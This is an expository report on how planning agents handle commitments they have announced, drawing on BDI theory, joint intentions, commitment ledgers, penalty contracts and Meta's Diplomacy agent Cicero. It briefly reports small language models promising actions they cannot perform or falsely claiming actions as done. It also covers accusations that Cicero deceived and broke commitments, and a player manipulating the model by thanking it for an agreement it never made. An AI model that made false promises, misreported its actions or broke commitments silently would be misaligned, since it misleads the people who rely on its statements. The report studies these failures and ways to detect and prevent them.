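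A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the intended result is still one of its goals. The table applies these rules to the statement "I will move to Sweden this turn".

| Strategy | When the agent may drop the intention | When Germany's announced move may change |
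|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Never before the fleet has moved, unless Germany wrongly thinks it already has |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or that success is no longer possible | If Germany concludes that the fleet cannot get to Sweden, for example because another unit has driven it out of the Skagerrak |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | As soon as Germany would rather have the fleet somewhere else |

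Only the open-minded Germany may switch to Denmark because of the French threat. A single-minded Germany would still have to go to Sweden, since finding a move it prefers doesn't make the original move impossible. A program that recalculates its best move each time and adopts the result behaves like an open-minded agent whose goals can change at every calculation.

Even single-minded commitment depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If Germany mistakenly concludes that the move is illegal, it may drop the move, and England loses its support order over an error it could have corrected. Blind commitment has the stranger flaw that the agent will always come to believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has. Rao and Georgeff can prove this because they assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, and a blind agent may give one up only when it believes it has succeeded.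 To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often find it hard to live up to that assumption.

The proofs for the other two strategies also require the agent to keep believing its aim is possible, or to keep it as a goal, until it succeeds. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent in a changing world cannot guarantee either. A single-minded Germany can therefore say that it won't change its mind just because it finds a better move, but not that it will never change its mind.

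An agent may also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its goals, but it doesn't reconsider a means once it has committed to it. This mix in Germany would suit England better than the reverse, because England's support order depends on where the German fleet goes this turn, and hardly at all on whether Germany still wants St. Petersburg next year.

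### Bold and cautious agents

These definitions specify what an agent may do under each strategy, but not which strategy works best. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated robot and an unpredictable simulated world, both adjustable, to study such questions by experiment. They hypothesized that the right way for an agent to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its environment.

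Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested commitment in a simplified Tileworld. Their agent moved around a grid with obstacles and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared as it traveled. They measured its effectiveness by comparing its score with the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how much of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering, from bold agents that finished the whole plan to cautious ones that reconsidered at every opportunity.

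Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on reviews that mostly confirmed what they were already doing. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better because they noticed when a target had gone and could turn to a new one. Boldness was more useful when planning took longer.

An example with invented numbers shows why planning time matters so much. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 36. If the hole stays open for 30 units, only the bold agent scores. If planning takes no time, both can arrive after 12 units, and the cautious agent can also change course on the way. If the hole closes after the bold agent's third step, the bold agent still walks the remaining nine.

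Suppose that each agent announces its target before setting out, and that at each step there is a 5 percent chance of news that makes another target better. The bold agent ignores the news and keeps the announced target. The cautious agent, which reviews its plan after each of the first 11 steps, has about a 43 percent chance of abandoning the announced target. An agent that reviews only after the fourth and eighth steps has about a 34 percent chance, if the news still matters at the time of the review.

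Cutting the number of reviews from 11 to two prevents fewer than a quarter of the broken statements. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, gives a much larger benefit if q stays the same when reviews become rarer, but here q rises because more news has piled up by the time of each review. With fewer reviews, the agent also finds out later that it will break its word, which leaves less time to warn a partner. To make its statements last, the agent needs to demand more of an alternative before switching, or stop reviewing its plan once it has announced it.

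Kinny and Georgeff's agents had no partners, so they lost only time when they abandoned a target. A designer who wanted the best score in a fast-changing Tileworld would choose a cautious agent, and if that agent also announced its targets, it would abandon many of the targets it had announced.

### Beliefs that rest on an intention

Whichever strategy an agent follows, dropping an intention affects the other plans it made on the assumption that it would act. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating this as a problem of keeping a database consistent. He later developed the idea in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

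van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)*, describe the proposal. A planner works out what to do and sends the results to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. Each intention is an action with a time attached, written (a, t), so going to Sweden next year would not fulfill an intention to go there this turn. Shoham set three conditions for the databases to be coherent:

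1. If one intended action immediately follows another, the results of the earlier one must not make the later one impossible.
2. An agent that intends an action cannot believe that the action's preconditions fail.
3. An agent that intends an action believes that its results will come about.

The second condition requires only that the agent not believe that the preconditions fail, so it can be met even if the agent is unsure whether they hold. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Bobby, a household robot that intends to cook dinner on the assumption that friends are coming, though it isn't sure that they are. Bobby would be sincere in announcing the dinner, but the listener wouldn't know that Bobby was only assuming the friends would come.

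In van Zee and colleagues' main example, Bobby can afford either food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It decides to buy food and cook in the afternoon. They call Bobby's beliefs strong if they don't depend on this decision, such as how much money it has, and weak if they follow only once its intentions are added, such as the belief that it will be able to cook. The table shows what happens if Bobby learns that it doesn't have enough money for food after all, assuming that it has no other way to get any.

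| What is in Bobby's databases | Type | After the news about the money |
|---|---|---|
| I can afford food | Strong belief | Goes, because the news contradicts it |
| I will buy food | Intention | Goes, because its precondition fails |
| There will be food in the house | Weak belief | Goes with the intention to buy food |
| I will be able to cook | Weak belief | Goes, because there will be no food |
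| I will cook this afternoon | Intention | Goes, because its precondition fails |
| Dinner will be ready | Weak belief | Goes with the intention to cook |

Bobby receives one new fact and has to remove six entries. If Bobby instead changed its mind and decided to buy cleaning equipment, it would still believe that it could have afforded food, but it would have to remove everything below that line. Adopting an intention may never change a strong belief, though, so Bobby can't conclude that it has enough money from its decision to go shopping.

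An agent's intentions must also be coherent together. Van Zee and Doder imagine a researcher who intends to attend both a workshop and a conference but has the budget for only one. These intentions counted as coherent under an earlier formal version of Shoham's idea, because each trip was possible separately. Van Zee and Doder instead require that the agent be able to carry out the whole sequence. Germany would fail the same test if it intended to send its fleet to Sweden for England and to Denmark for someone else in the same turn.

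A plan can pass the test and still be unacceptable. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food first and equipment two steps later, and the only way to pay for both is to rob a bank in between. Van Zee and colleagues note that the databases may imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby would do anything to avoid it. Someone who heard Bobby announce both purchases would not know that they depended on a robbery.

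### The listener's copy

A listener's beliefs can depend on the speaker's intention, just as Bobby's belief about cooking depends on Bobby's own intention. In another of van Zee and colleagues' stories, Bobby's owner asks it to buy ingredients at 2 p.m. and cook at 6. Around noon, the owner's partner tells Bobby to clean the house, which takes three hours, so Bobby misses the shopping. At 6 the owner, sitting at the kitchen table, has to call Bobby to find out why there is no dinner.

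If Bobby's databases worked as Shoham proposed, it would have stopped expecting to cook once it gave up its intention to shop. The owner's expectation was a copy of that belief, and nothing removed it. Similarly, when Germany turns to Denmark, a coherent Germany stops believing that its fleet will be in Sweden and drops any plans that depended on this. England still believes it, and its support order stands. Germany meets all three coherence conditions, and none of them requires it to tell England about the change.

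Telling Germany to keep its databases coherent would also fail to protect England's interests when intentions conflict, because coherence alone doesn't determine which intention Germany should drop. In van Zee and colleagues' theory, the agent has already committed itself to the newest intention, so it must revise its databases to accommodate that intention by any means short of revising strong beliefs. It may have to drop older intentions, and having announced an intention gives that intention no extra protection.

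In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque extend their theory by letting one agent's intention depend on its beliefs about another's, which they call a preliminary account of interpersonal commitments. England could intend to support Germany's move only as long as it believes that Germany intends to make it. England could then drop its support order when it learned that Germany's intention had changed, but Germany would not be obliged to tell England.

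Levesque and colleagues show how easily one of two such agents can abandon the other. Driver A leads driver B, who doesn't know the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. On the way, A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives either. He now believes his goal is impossible, so he may drop it under the definition of a persistent goal, as even a single-minded agent could. Levesque and colleagues write that nothing in the agreement stops A "from just speeding away". They therefore add a commitment to tell the partner that the goal now seems impossible. Without that commitment, A breaks no rule of rational intention by leaving, and B has no claim against him under any of these theories.

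## What should an agent do when it drops a plan it has announced?

If driver A speeds away when he realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he breaks no rule of individual intention. For the convoy to hold together, A needs a duty to B that continues even after he drops his own plan.

### The duty to tell a partner

Levesque and colleagues show that the problem can't be repaired by treating the two drivers as one agent, which must keep its goal until they mutually believe that they have reached it or never can. Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. If A alone discovers that he can't lead B home, he has to drop the goal at once. The pair then no longer shares the goal, although the drivers hold neither of the mutual beliefs that would let them give it up.

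Their solution asks less of each driver. Until the two agree on how things stand, each must be in one of these states:

- He still wants to reach the goal.
- He believes they have reached it, and wants to make that a mutual belief.
- He believes they can never reach it, and wants to make that a mutual belief.

Partners who start with a shared goal and keep to this rule have a joint persistent goal. Levesque and colleagues prove that when one partner privately finds that the goal is achieved or impossible, a commitment to tell the other replaces its commitment to the goal, so A may stop leading but must keep trying to let B know.

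The duty also makes silence informative. When B is following A in a car, A can assume that B is still following until B signals otherwise, and neither may leave merely because he suspects that the other has. Without the duty, even two considerate drivers can lose each other, because if B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) extends the same duty to a partner whose reason for the goal no longer holds. Under an unconditional joint goal, Germany would not be allowed to switch to Denmark. If Germany and England had agreed on the move only as long as Denmark was safe, Germany could switch, but it would have to tell England that the condition had failed.

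Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always bring about the mutual belief they need, which is a strong assumption when messages may arrive late or not at all. Their definition also excludes suspicious partners, so few alliances in Diplomacy would qualify. If England doubts Germany's goals, they have no mutual belief and therefore no joint commitment, and Germany has no duty under the theory.

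### Whom to tell, and when

In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings distinguishes commitments from conventions, the rules for reconsidering them. A convention lists when an agent should review a commitment and what it should then do, including whom it should tell. Two agents can therefore make the same commitment under different conventions. England could ask for a convention when it makes the agreement by adding "and tell me if that changes."

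Which partners the agent should tell depends on how much each one needs the pledge. Jennings calls a partner's dependency on a commitment strong if the partner can't succeed without it, and weak if the commitment only helps. England's support order depends strongly on Germany's move, because the order achieves nothing if the German fleet goes elsewhere. Italy might depend on the move weakly, if a German fleet in Sweden would merely keep Russia busy. In a sample convention for agents with limited capacity to communicate, an agent that drops a commitment as unattainable or pointless must tell every strongly dependent partner, but it tells weakly dependent ones only if it has capacity to spare.

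Agents with a joint commitment face a stricter minimum requirement. Each must tell all the others when its commitment to the shared goal or to the team changes, and Jennings says it should do so as soon as possible. But he warns against announcing every change. In one planning system he reviews, reports of minor changes could have set off a chain of further changes, so the agents reported only significant ones. Agents can also need fewer corrections if they announce only as much detail as their partners need.

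### Keeping a record of what one owes

To notify the right partners, an agent has to remember what it told them. Its current plan is no help, because the plan no longer contains the move it announced. Munindar Singh, whose objection about Kohl and Mount Everest appeared earlier, proposed treating a commitment as a relation between agents that doesn't reduce to anyone's private intentions. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes it as

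C(x, y, G, p),

where x is the debtor, who owes something, y is the creditor, to whom x owes it, G is the group whose norms apply, and p is the condition that x must bring about. Six operations change such a record.

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | Germany agrees to order the move to Sweden |
| Discharge | The condition comes true | Germany orders the move |
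| Cancel | The debtor revokes the commitment, as far as the group's rules allow | Germany withdraws and tells England |
| Release | The creditor or the group lets the debtor off | England says that it no longer needs the move |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | Russia agrees to occupy Sweden instead |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | England passes its claim to France |

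If Germany switches its plan to Denmark without telling England, it performs none of these operations. Germany no longer intends to do what it announced, but its commitment is still on record and England still has a claim to it. Singh holds that agents must generally be able to cancel commitments, though not whenever they like, and he leaves each group to decide when a debtor may cancel. One possible rule lets an agent cancel a commitment only if it also cancels a related one, which would stop Germany from withdrawing its move while still demanding England's support.

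Later versions add a precondition and a time window. The window gives a time frame to persistent goals that would otherwise have no date.

With such a record, a planner can compare each new plan with everything it has said. Suppose that Germany now prefers to send the fleet to Denmark and has made these statements:

| Said to | Statement | Status | Does the new plan conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The fleet will order a move to Sweden this turn | Live | Yes |
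| France | The army in Munich will stay out of Burgundy this turn | Live | No |
| Italy | The army in Munich will stay out of Tyrolia this turn | Released by Italy | No need to check |

Germany needs to correct only its statement to England. If it had told England only that it wouldn't attack Norway, it would have nothing to correct. Before adopting the new plan, Germany can also check whether it would have to correct anything, and count breaking its word as a drawback when it compares Denmark with Sweden.

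*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested a record of this kind with language models. Each agent could log a promise, change its status and see its own ledger after every message. With the ledger, the share of released promises that the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out fell from 67 to 6 percent, and Gemma's share fell from 53 to 4 percent. Llama logged 97 percent of releases but still carried out 24 percent of released promises, so keeping a record doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. The agent must also know who may release a promise. Qwen's accuracy score rose only from 32 to 33 percent with the ledger alone, but reached 48 percent when the researchers also gave it an explicit policy on releases.

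Other recent designs make notification and checking part of the commitment. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent must both do the work and communicate consequential changes to fulfill a commitment. The system links each live commitment to the ones it supports, which would help Germany see who is relying on the fleet. The system in *GenCoord* (2026) creates a commitment only when both agents' plans agree on who does what, then compares that commitment with a log of what the agents did.

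A creditor that isn't told of the change can sometimes detect it. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes how to monitor a debtor's actions for signs that it is no longer pursuing the promised result. This works when a delivery robot turns away from its destination with many steps left. It wouldn't help England within a turn, because Germany reveals its order only when England can no longer change its own.

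### Paying to leave an agreement

Even prompt notice may leave England worse off than if it had never relied on Germany. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes agreements that let either party withdraw for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed when the agreement is made. The penalty can range from zero, which leaves both parties free, to an amount so high that the agreement is fully binding.

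The penalty partly replaces a condition such as "unless France threatens Denmark", and the parties don't have to foresee what might change or check that it has happened. Sandholm and Lesser add that a full list of conditions could grow enormous, since combinations of events may matter.

When the penalty for switching plans equals the partner's loss, the speaker switches only if its gain exceeds that loss. In an invented case, switching would gain the speaker 8. If the partner would lose 5, the speaker switches, gives the partner 5 as the penalty and keeps 3, so the partner is no worse off. If the partner would lose 10, switching would leave the speaker 2 worse off, so it keeps to the plan it announced.

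A penalty set too low or too high loses this property. If the partner would lose 10 but the penalty is only 2, the speaker switches and, after the penalty, gains 6 while the partner loses 8. If the partner would lose 5 but the penalty is 12, the speaker keeps to a plan that both could have profited from abandoning. The parties must also set the penalty before they know how much the partner will lose, and the partner has a reason to overstate that loss.

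A right to withdraw can let two parties reach an agreement when no binding one would suit both. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a contractor needs a task done, and a contractee could do it. Both expect outside offers later. The contractor may find someone else to do the task for anything from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and the contractee may find other work paying from 0 to 110, with an average of 55. No binding price suits both, because the contractor won't pay more than 50 and the contractee won't accept less than 55. But if they agree on 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the contractor withdraws and 20 if the contractee does, the contractor pays about 45.8 on average instead of 50, and the contractee receives about 61.7 instead of 55.

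The same example shows the known weakness of these contracts. With a price of 52.5 and a penalty of 20, the contractee would gain by leaving for any offer above 72.5. But it must declare its decision first, and the contractor has a 22.5 percent chance of withdrawing and paying it 30, so it does better to stay unless its offer is above about 87.

The speaker who gains 8 by switching may face the same temptation. Suppose that either party owes the other 5 for withdrawing, and that the speaker must decide first. Leaving now is worth 3. If the speaker stays and the partner then withdraws, the speaker collects 5 and can switch without paying, for a total of 13. If the partner doesn't withdraw, the speaker gains nothing. It should stay if it thinks the chance that the partner will withdraw is above 3 in 13, or about 23 percent. When both parties hold out in this way, they can remain stuck in an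 agreement that each would pay to leave, and neither tells the other that it wants to leave.

Sandholm and Lesser show that the contracts can benefit both sides despite this behavior, and they suggest ways to organize withdrawals. If the parties declare their decisions in turn, the last one has nothing left to wait for. If both want to go last, each can send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. They also propose penalties that rise over time, mainly to prevent endless cycles of leaving and rejoining, but these would also reward an agent for giving notice early.

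Someone still has to collect the penalty. In Diplomacy, a player who breaks an agreement pays only through what the other players do next.

### Revising messages before sending them

An agent doesn't owe anyone a correction for a message it hasn't sent. *Proactive AI* (Yang, October 2026), a proposal, applies this to chat assistants that can message users unprompted. The assistant keeps its future messages in a queue that it can replan. For example, when a user mentions an interview the next day, the assistant prepares a good-luck message to send in the morning. If the user then says the interview is off, the assistant can remove the message from the queue, whereas an ordinary timer would still send it.

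Yang's queue holds "Send" entries, which contain a drafted message, and "Reconsider" entries, which contain only a time at which the assistant will decide whether to say anything. When a drafted message comes due, the language model must confirm, rewrite, postpone or cancel it based on everything that has happened since. If the user writes while the model is still deciding, the system discards the unfinished decision and starts again with the new message included.

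A negotiating agent could draft an announcement of its plan early, hold it in such a queue, and withdraw it without harm if the plan changed before the message was sent. Announcing plans later means the agent drops fewer plans it has announced, but it gives the agent's partner less time to prepare.

Yang offers an open-source prototype and one illustrative dialogue, but no measurements of how often the system prevents stale messages. The design also covers only unsent messages. If the assistant has told the user "I'll check on you tomorrow" and then cancels the queued message, it breaks its word without telling the user. To prevent this, the system would need to link the queue to a record of what the assistant has said.

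In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower check on messages before delivery. It looks for promises that an assistant has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes. Without tools or any information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made such promises, or falsely reported an action as done, in 45.9 percent of replies. Having the models rewrite flagged replies cut this by 42.5 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 percent of replies without any checker.

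When the small models had a scheduling tool, they failed in 14.8 percent of replies. Rewriting cut this rate by 12.5 percentage points and increased refusals of feasible requests by only 0.8 points. Instructions never to promise an unscheduled action cut failures by only 4.4 points and increased such refusals by 8.8. Rewriting didn't make the models use the scheduler, though, so a user might get an honest answer and still no reminder. The checker compares promises with the assistant's tools, but a planning agent would also have to compare them with its current plan.

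### A procedure for corrections

An agent can combine these methods as follows:

1. Before sending a statement, check that it matches the current plan and that the agent is able to do what it says.
2. Log the statement, with the listener, the action, the deadline, any conditions, and whether it was a promise.
3. Replan when new information arrives.
4. Compare the new plan with every live entry in the log. If nothing conflicts, send nothing.
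5. If there is a conflict, estimate the gain from switching and what the listener would lose if it heard now.
6. Keep the old plan if the loss is greater than the gain. Otherwise, correct the statement at once, and compensate the listener for any loss that remains.
7. Update the log. If the correction announces a new plan, log that too.

Step 6 depends on the wording of the original statement. If Germany said "I intend to move to Sweden," it may owe England only a prompt correction. "I promise" gives England a claim, so Germany should ask to be released from the promise or offer something in return. In either case, the correction limits the damage but does not undo it.

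The outcome also depends on when the agent notices the conflict. The next table uses the earlier example of the speaker who gains 8 by switching, on the assumption that the partner loses less the sooner it hears about the change.

| When the partner hears | Partner's loss | Speaker's gain after paying for it | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 7 | Corrects, pays 1 and switches |
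| Halfway to the deadline | 5 | 3 | Corrects, pays 5 and switches |
| Too late to adjust | 10 | −2 | Keeps its word |

An agent that has to compensate its partner therefore has a selfish reason to give notice early, since a delay from the first row to the second leaves it 4 worse off. Without compensation, it would gain 8 in every row, and the delay would hurt only its partner.

### Late, revealing and frequent corrections

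An agent may drop a plan too late to tell anyone. Suppose Germany announces the move at the start of ten rounds of replanning, with a 5 percent chance of dropping it in each, and the talks end before the last three rounds. Even if Germany reports every change it can, there is about a 10 percent chance that it will drop the move after the talks end, leaving England with a false, uncorrected announcement. Germany could prevent this by fixing its announced moves when the talks end, if it is willing to ignore anything it learns afterwards.

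A correction can also reveal the new plan, and the weakness that prompted it, to a rival. Germany can limit what it reveals by withdrawing the old statement without giving a new one, as in "Don't count on my fleet in Sweden." England then knows enough to use its own fleet elsewhere, although it may wonder whether Germany now plans to attack Norway.

If Germany does plan to attack Norway, even this minimal correction could ruin the attack. Germany would then be tempted to report its harmless changes of plan and hide the harmful ones. Once England suspects this, it can no longer treat silence as a sign that the agreement stands, and the duty to inform loses its main benefit. The procedure therefore works best when the partners' interests mostly agree, or when the penalty for hiding a change is larger than the gain from surprise.

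Frequent corrections can make an agent useless as a partner even if each one is honest and prompt. In the earlier example, England gained 1 point by supporting Germany's move instead of using its fleet elsewhere. If England loses half a point each time it must rearrange its plans with others, two reversals cancel that gain, and England would do better to ignore Germany from the start. Germany can prevent this by announcing its plans later or by sticking to them more firmly once announced.

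An agent that owes only a correction when it drops a plan can also abuse that rule. Germany could promise the same fleet to England and to Russia, wait until both had turned down other offers, and then promptly tell one of them that it was withdrawing. It would have met its duty to inform, but the partner it dropped would still have lost the other offers. Requiring compensation discourages this tactic, because Germany would have to make up for those lost offers as well as for any wasted orders.

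## How did Cicero tie its messages to its current plan?

The procedure for corrections begins with a check that a statement matches the current plan. Cicero, which Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, was an early attempt to make a language model's messages follow a separate planner, and it remains the best documented. Its language model is small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, but Meta published the code, and Brown and colleagues released the data behind their figures, so readers can trace how a plan became a message almost step by step.

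Cicero's designers wanted each message to match the moves the agent would play if the conversation ended there, a narrower goal than keeping every agreement. *AI Deception* (2023) later accused Cicero of premeditated deception, and Wongkamjan and colleagues measured its broken commitments.

Cicero first predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversations. A planner then refined those predictions and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was about to address. The language model wrote several candidate messages based on these moves, and filters threw out the bad ones.

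### What an intent is

The intent of a message, as defined earlier, is what its sender and recipient would most likely do if no dialogue followed it. Brown and colleagues include their actions in several later turns as well as the current one. In symbols,

z = arg max P(a, b | no further dialogue),

where a and b are the actions of the sender and the recipient, and "arg max" picks the pair with the highest probability.

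Because of the condition about dialogue, the intent of a sincere "I will move to Sweden" is still the move to Sweden, even if a later message leads the sender to move the fleet to Denmark instead.

An intent covers two players because most bargaining in Diplomacy is about joint moves. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Italy plans to enter Bulgaria with Austria's support, and the resulting message is "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Italy thereby reveals its own move and requests one from Austria.

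Intents contain only moves. Brown and colleagues considered adding the moves of third parties, or a tone of voice, but these are harder to annotate in human messages and for a planner to select. As a result, Cicero had little control over its explanations. It could state its move accurately and still give a reason that had no basis in the plan.

### Labeling human messages with plans

To learn to express plans in messages, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the intents behind them. Brown and colleagues had millions of messages from human games and the orders that players eventually gave, but no record of what each player was planning while writing. The final orders are a poor substitute because players sometimes lie or change their minds. If Germany wrote "I will move to Sweden" and then ordered a move to Denmark, the message would be labeled "Denmark". A model trained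 on many such pairs would learn to write "Sweden" while planning to move to Denmark.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained a separate intent model to infer which moves a conversation pointed to, and used it to label every message. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how they made these labels match the content of the messages more closely.

They began by removing suspect turns from the intent model's training data. Each turn received a "lie score", based on how likely some player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn":

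L = max over i, j of Σ P(m from i to j | s, D).

The sum runs over a list of such complaints, m. D is the turn's dialogue, s is the state of the game when the next turn starts, and P is a language model's estimate of how likely player i is to send complaint m to player j. The turn's score is the highest total for any pair of players. Brown and colleagues dropped the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores.

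The Cicero paper uses "lie" more broadly than this report does. Players who feel betrayed also complain about sincere promises that were later dropped, so the score picks up broken commitments of every kind. That suited its purpose, because any mismatch between messages and orders would have been misleading training data for the intent model.

The lies stayed in the training data of the language model that wrote Cicero's messages, but they now had different labels. The intent model had learned mostly from turns in which players' messages matched their orders, so it tended to predict the orders that a message promised. If a player wrote "I'll stay out of Belgium" as a lie, the message would typically get the label "stays out of Belgium", and the language model would learn to write such messages when Cicero planned to stay out of Belgium.

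To handle changes of mind, Brown and colleagues had the intent model label each message using only the conversation up to that message, so nothing said later could affect the label. They also added two invented messages at that point, in which each player told the other, "I've entered those orders." These signaled that the players had agreed, and the model then predicted the moves they had just discussed.

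To test the labels, the researchers marked 194 messages by hand with the orders each one mentioned. For example, they marked "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with the order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They then counted how often the predicted moves included the marked orders. Each row of the table adds one improvement to the row above it.

| Version of the intent model | Labels that included the marked orders |
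|---|---|
| Base model | 77% |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Added the invented agreement messages | 93% |
| Dropped the 5 percent most suspect turns | 97% |

Dropping the suspect turns corrected about eight of the 194 labels, fewer than either of the other changes did. The test also measures whether the labels agree with the text of a message, not with the writer's real plan, which nobody recorded. When a message is a lie, its text differs from the plan, and the designers wanted the label to follow the text.

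### From the plan to the message

During a game, the planner supplied the intents. It produced a single action for Cicero, meaning one order for each of its units, and a range of likely actions for each of the other players. Brown and colleagues limited the planner to a single action for Cicero to keep Cicero's talk consistent with its behavior. If the planner had produced two, Cicero could have told England about one and played the other.

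The partner's part of the intent was more a proposal than a forecast. The planner considered actions that were at least a tenth as likely as the partner's most likely one, and chose the one that was best for Cicero. The action also had to be something people would plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation. Suppose Cicero was playing Germany and England's most likely action had a probability of 60 percent. Supporting the German fleet into Sweden could qualify with a probability of 6 percent, and Cicero might ask England to do it.

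A message could match the plan but omit the part that mattered most to its recipient. In a demonstration, Brown and colleagues gave the language model a plan in which England sends an army to Norway and moves aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. The model's message to Germany mentioned both moves, but its message to Russia was only a question about whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway.

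Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest intent at the end of the turn. If a message contained a false statement about Cicero's own orders for that turn, either the statement didn't match Cicero's intent when the message was sent or the planner changed the intent afterwards.

Another demonstration shows how much one reply could change Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, is at war with England and has just suggested that they stop fighting.

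| England's reply | What Cicero then planned |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France also pulls back | Withdraw its fleet as agreed and begin moving armies away from the coast; it put the chance of an English retreat at 85 percent |
| Refuses, saying that it cannot trust France | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep armies on the coast; it put the chance of an English attack at about 90 percent |
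| Agrees, but asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland as well | Withdraw the fleet but leave the armies where they can defend |

An agent that had fixed its moves when it made the offer would have been wrong in at least one of these cases. Replanning also helped Cicero coordinate across the whole league. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They counted how often a support order between Cicero and another player matched the move the supported unit made. This happened 2.6 times per game with the final orders and would have happened 2.1 times with the early ones. The human players in those games did so 3.5 times per game.

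In fast games, Cicero's messages matched its current plan only approximately. The league allowed only five minutes for talks, and Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. To keep up, Brown and colleagues ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine. A new message from Russia did not interrupt a message that Cicero was already preparing for England, so England might receive a message based on the plan Cicero had before Russia wrote.

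Statements about later turns had even less planning behind them. The planner worked out moves only for the current turn, and a model trained to imitate people filled in the rest of the intent with what a human might plan next. Planning later turns would have taken more time, and the position would probably have changed by then. If Cicero wrote "I'll help you into Denmark next year", the offer was based on a guess about typical human play, and the planner had not checked whether keeping it would be in Cicero's interest.

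### How much earlier talk weighed on the next move

Whenever Cicero recomputed its plan, it chose the action a that maximized

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected final score if it plays a and the other players act as predicted. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average across a game's seven players is 1/7, or about 0.143. A model trained on human games estimates τ(a), the probability that a human in Cicero's place would play a, given the board and the conversation so far. The logarithm is natural, and λ sets the weight of human-like play relative to the expected score.

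An agreement affected the choice partly through τ. People who have agreed to go to Sweden usually go there, so the agreement raises τ for Sweden and lowers it for Denmark. If the conversation makes Denmark 100 times less likely, Denmark loses

0.003 × ln 100 ≈ 0.014

of expected score in the comparison. That is about a tenth of what an average player earns in the whole game.

| How much less likely the conversation makes an action | Deduction | As a share of an average score |
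|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.007 | 5% |
| 100 times | 0.014 | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.021 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.041 | 29% |

A single supply center can be worth more than any of these deductions. In the league, each player's score was the square of its number of centers, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose a game is about to end with six players on five centers and one on four. A player with five would score 25/166, or 0.151, but taking a center from another player with five would raise its score to 36/168, or 0.214. The gain of 0.064 is more than four times the deduction for an action that the conversation has made 100 times less likely. By this rule, Cicero would break such an agreement if doing so raised its chance of taking the center by more than about 22 percentage points.

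The deduction also depended on how people behave, since τ predicts what people will do rather than recording what they promised. If 90 percent of people who made this agreement went to Sweden and 5 percent went to Denmark, Sweden would be only 18 times as likely as Denmark, and its advantage would fall to 0.009. An agreement that people often break therefore influenced Cicero less, even if Cicero's partner was relying on it completely.

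A larger λ would have held Cicero more firmly to its agreements, but also to agreements that other players invented. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the imitation model, playing England, puts a 94 percent probability on sending an army to Norway. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, yet the model now puts an 85 percent probability on Belgium. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, and the model had learned the association. With λ at 0.003, the trick would do little. If Norway kept all of the remaining 15 percent, Belgium would gain an advantage of only about 0.005. With a log like Singh's of the commitments it had actually made, Cicero could have distinguished real agreements from invented ones and given the real ones more weight.

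Cicero generally used larger values of λ to predict the other players than to choose its own actions. These values ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 and were adjusted for how uncertain the position was. At the top of that range, before the adjustment, an action that the conversation made 100 times less likely would lose 1.4, more than a player can score by winning outright. Cicero thus allowed for partners who would stick closely to what the conversation implied. Brown and colleagues deliberately gave Cicero itself more freedom, so that it could deviate when the most human-like action was a poor one.

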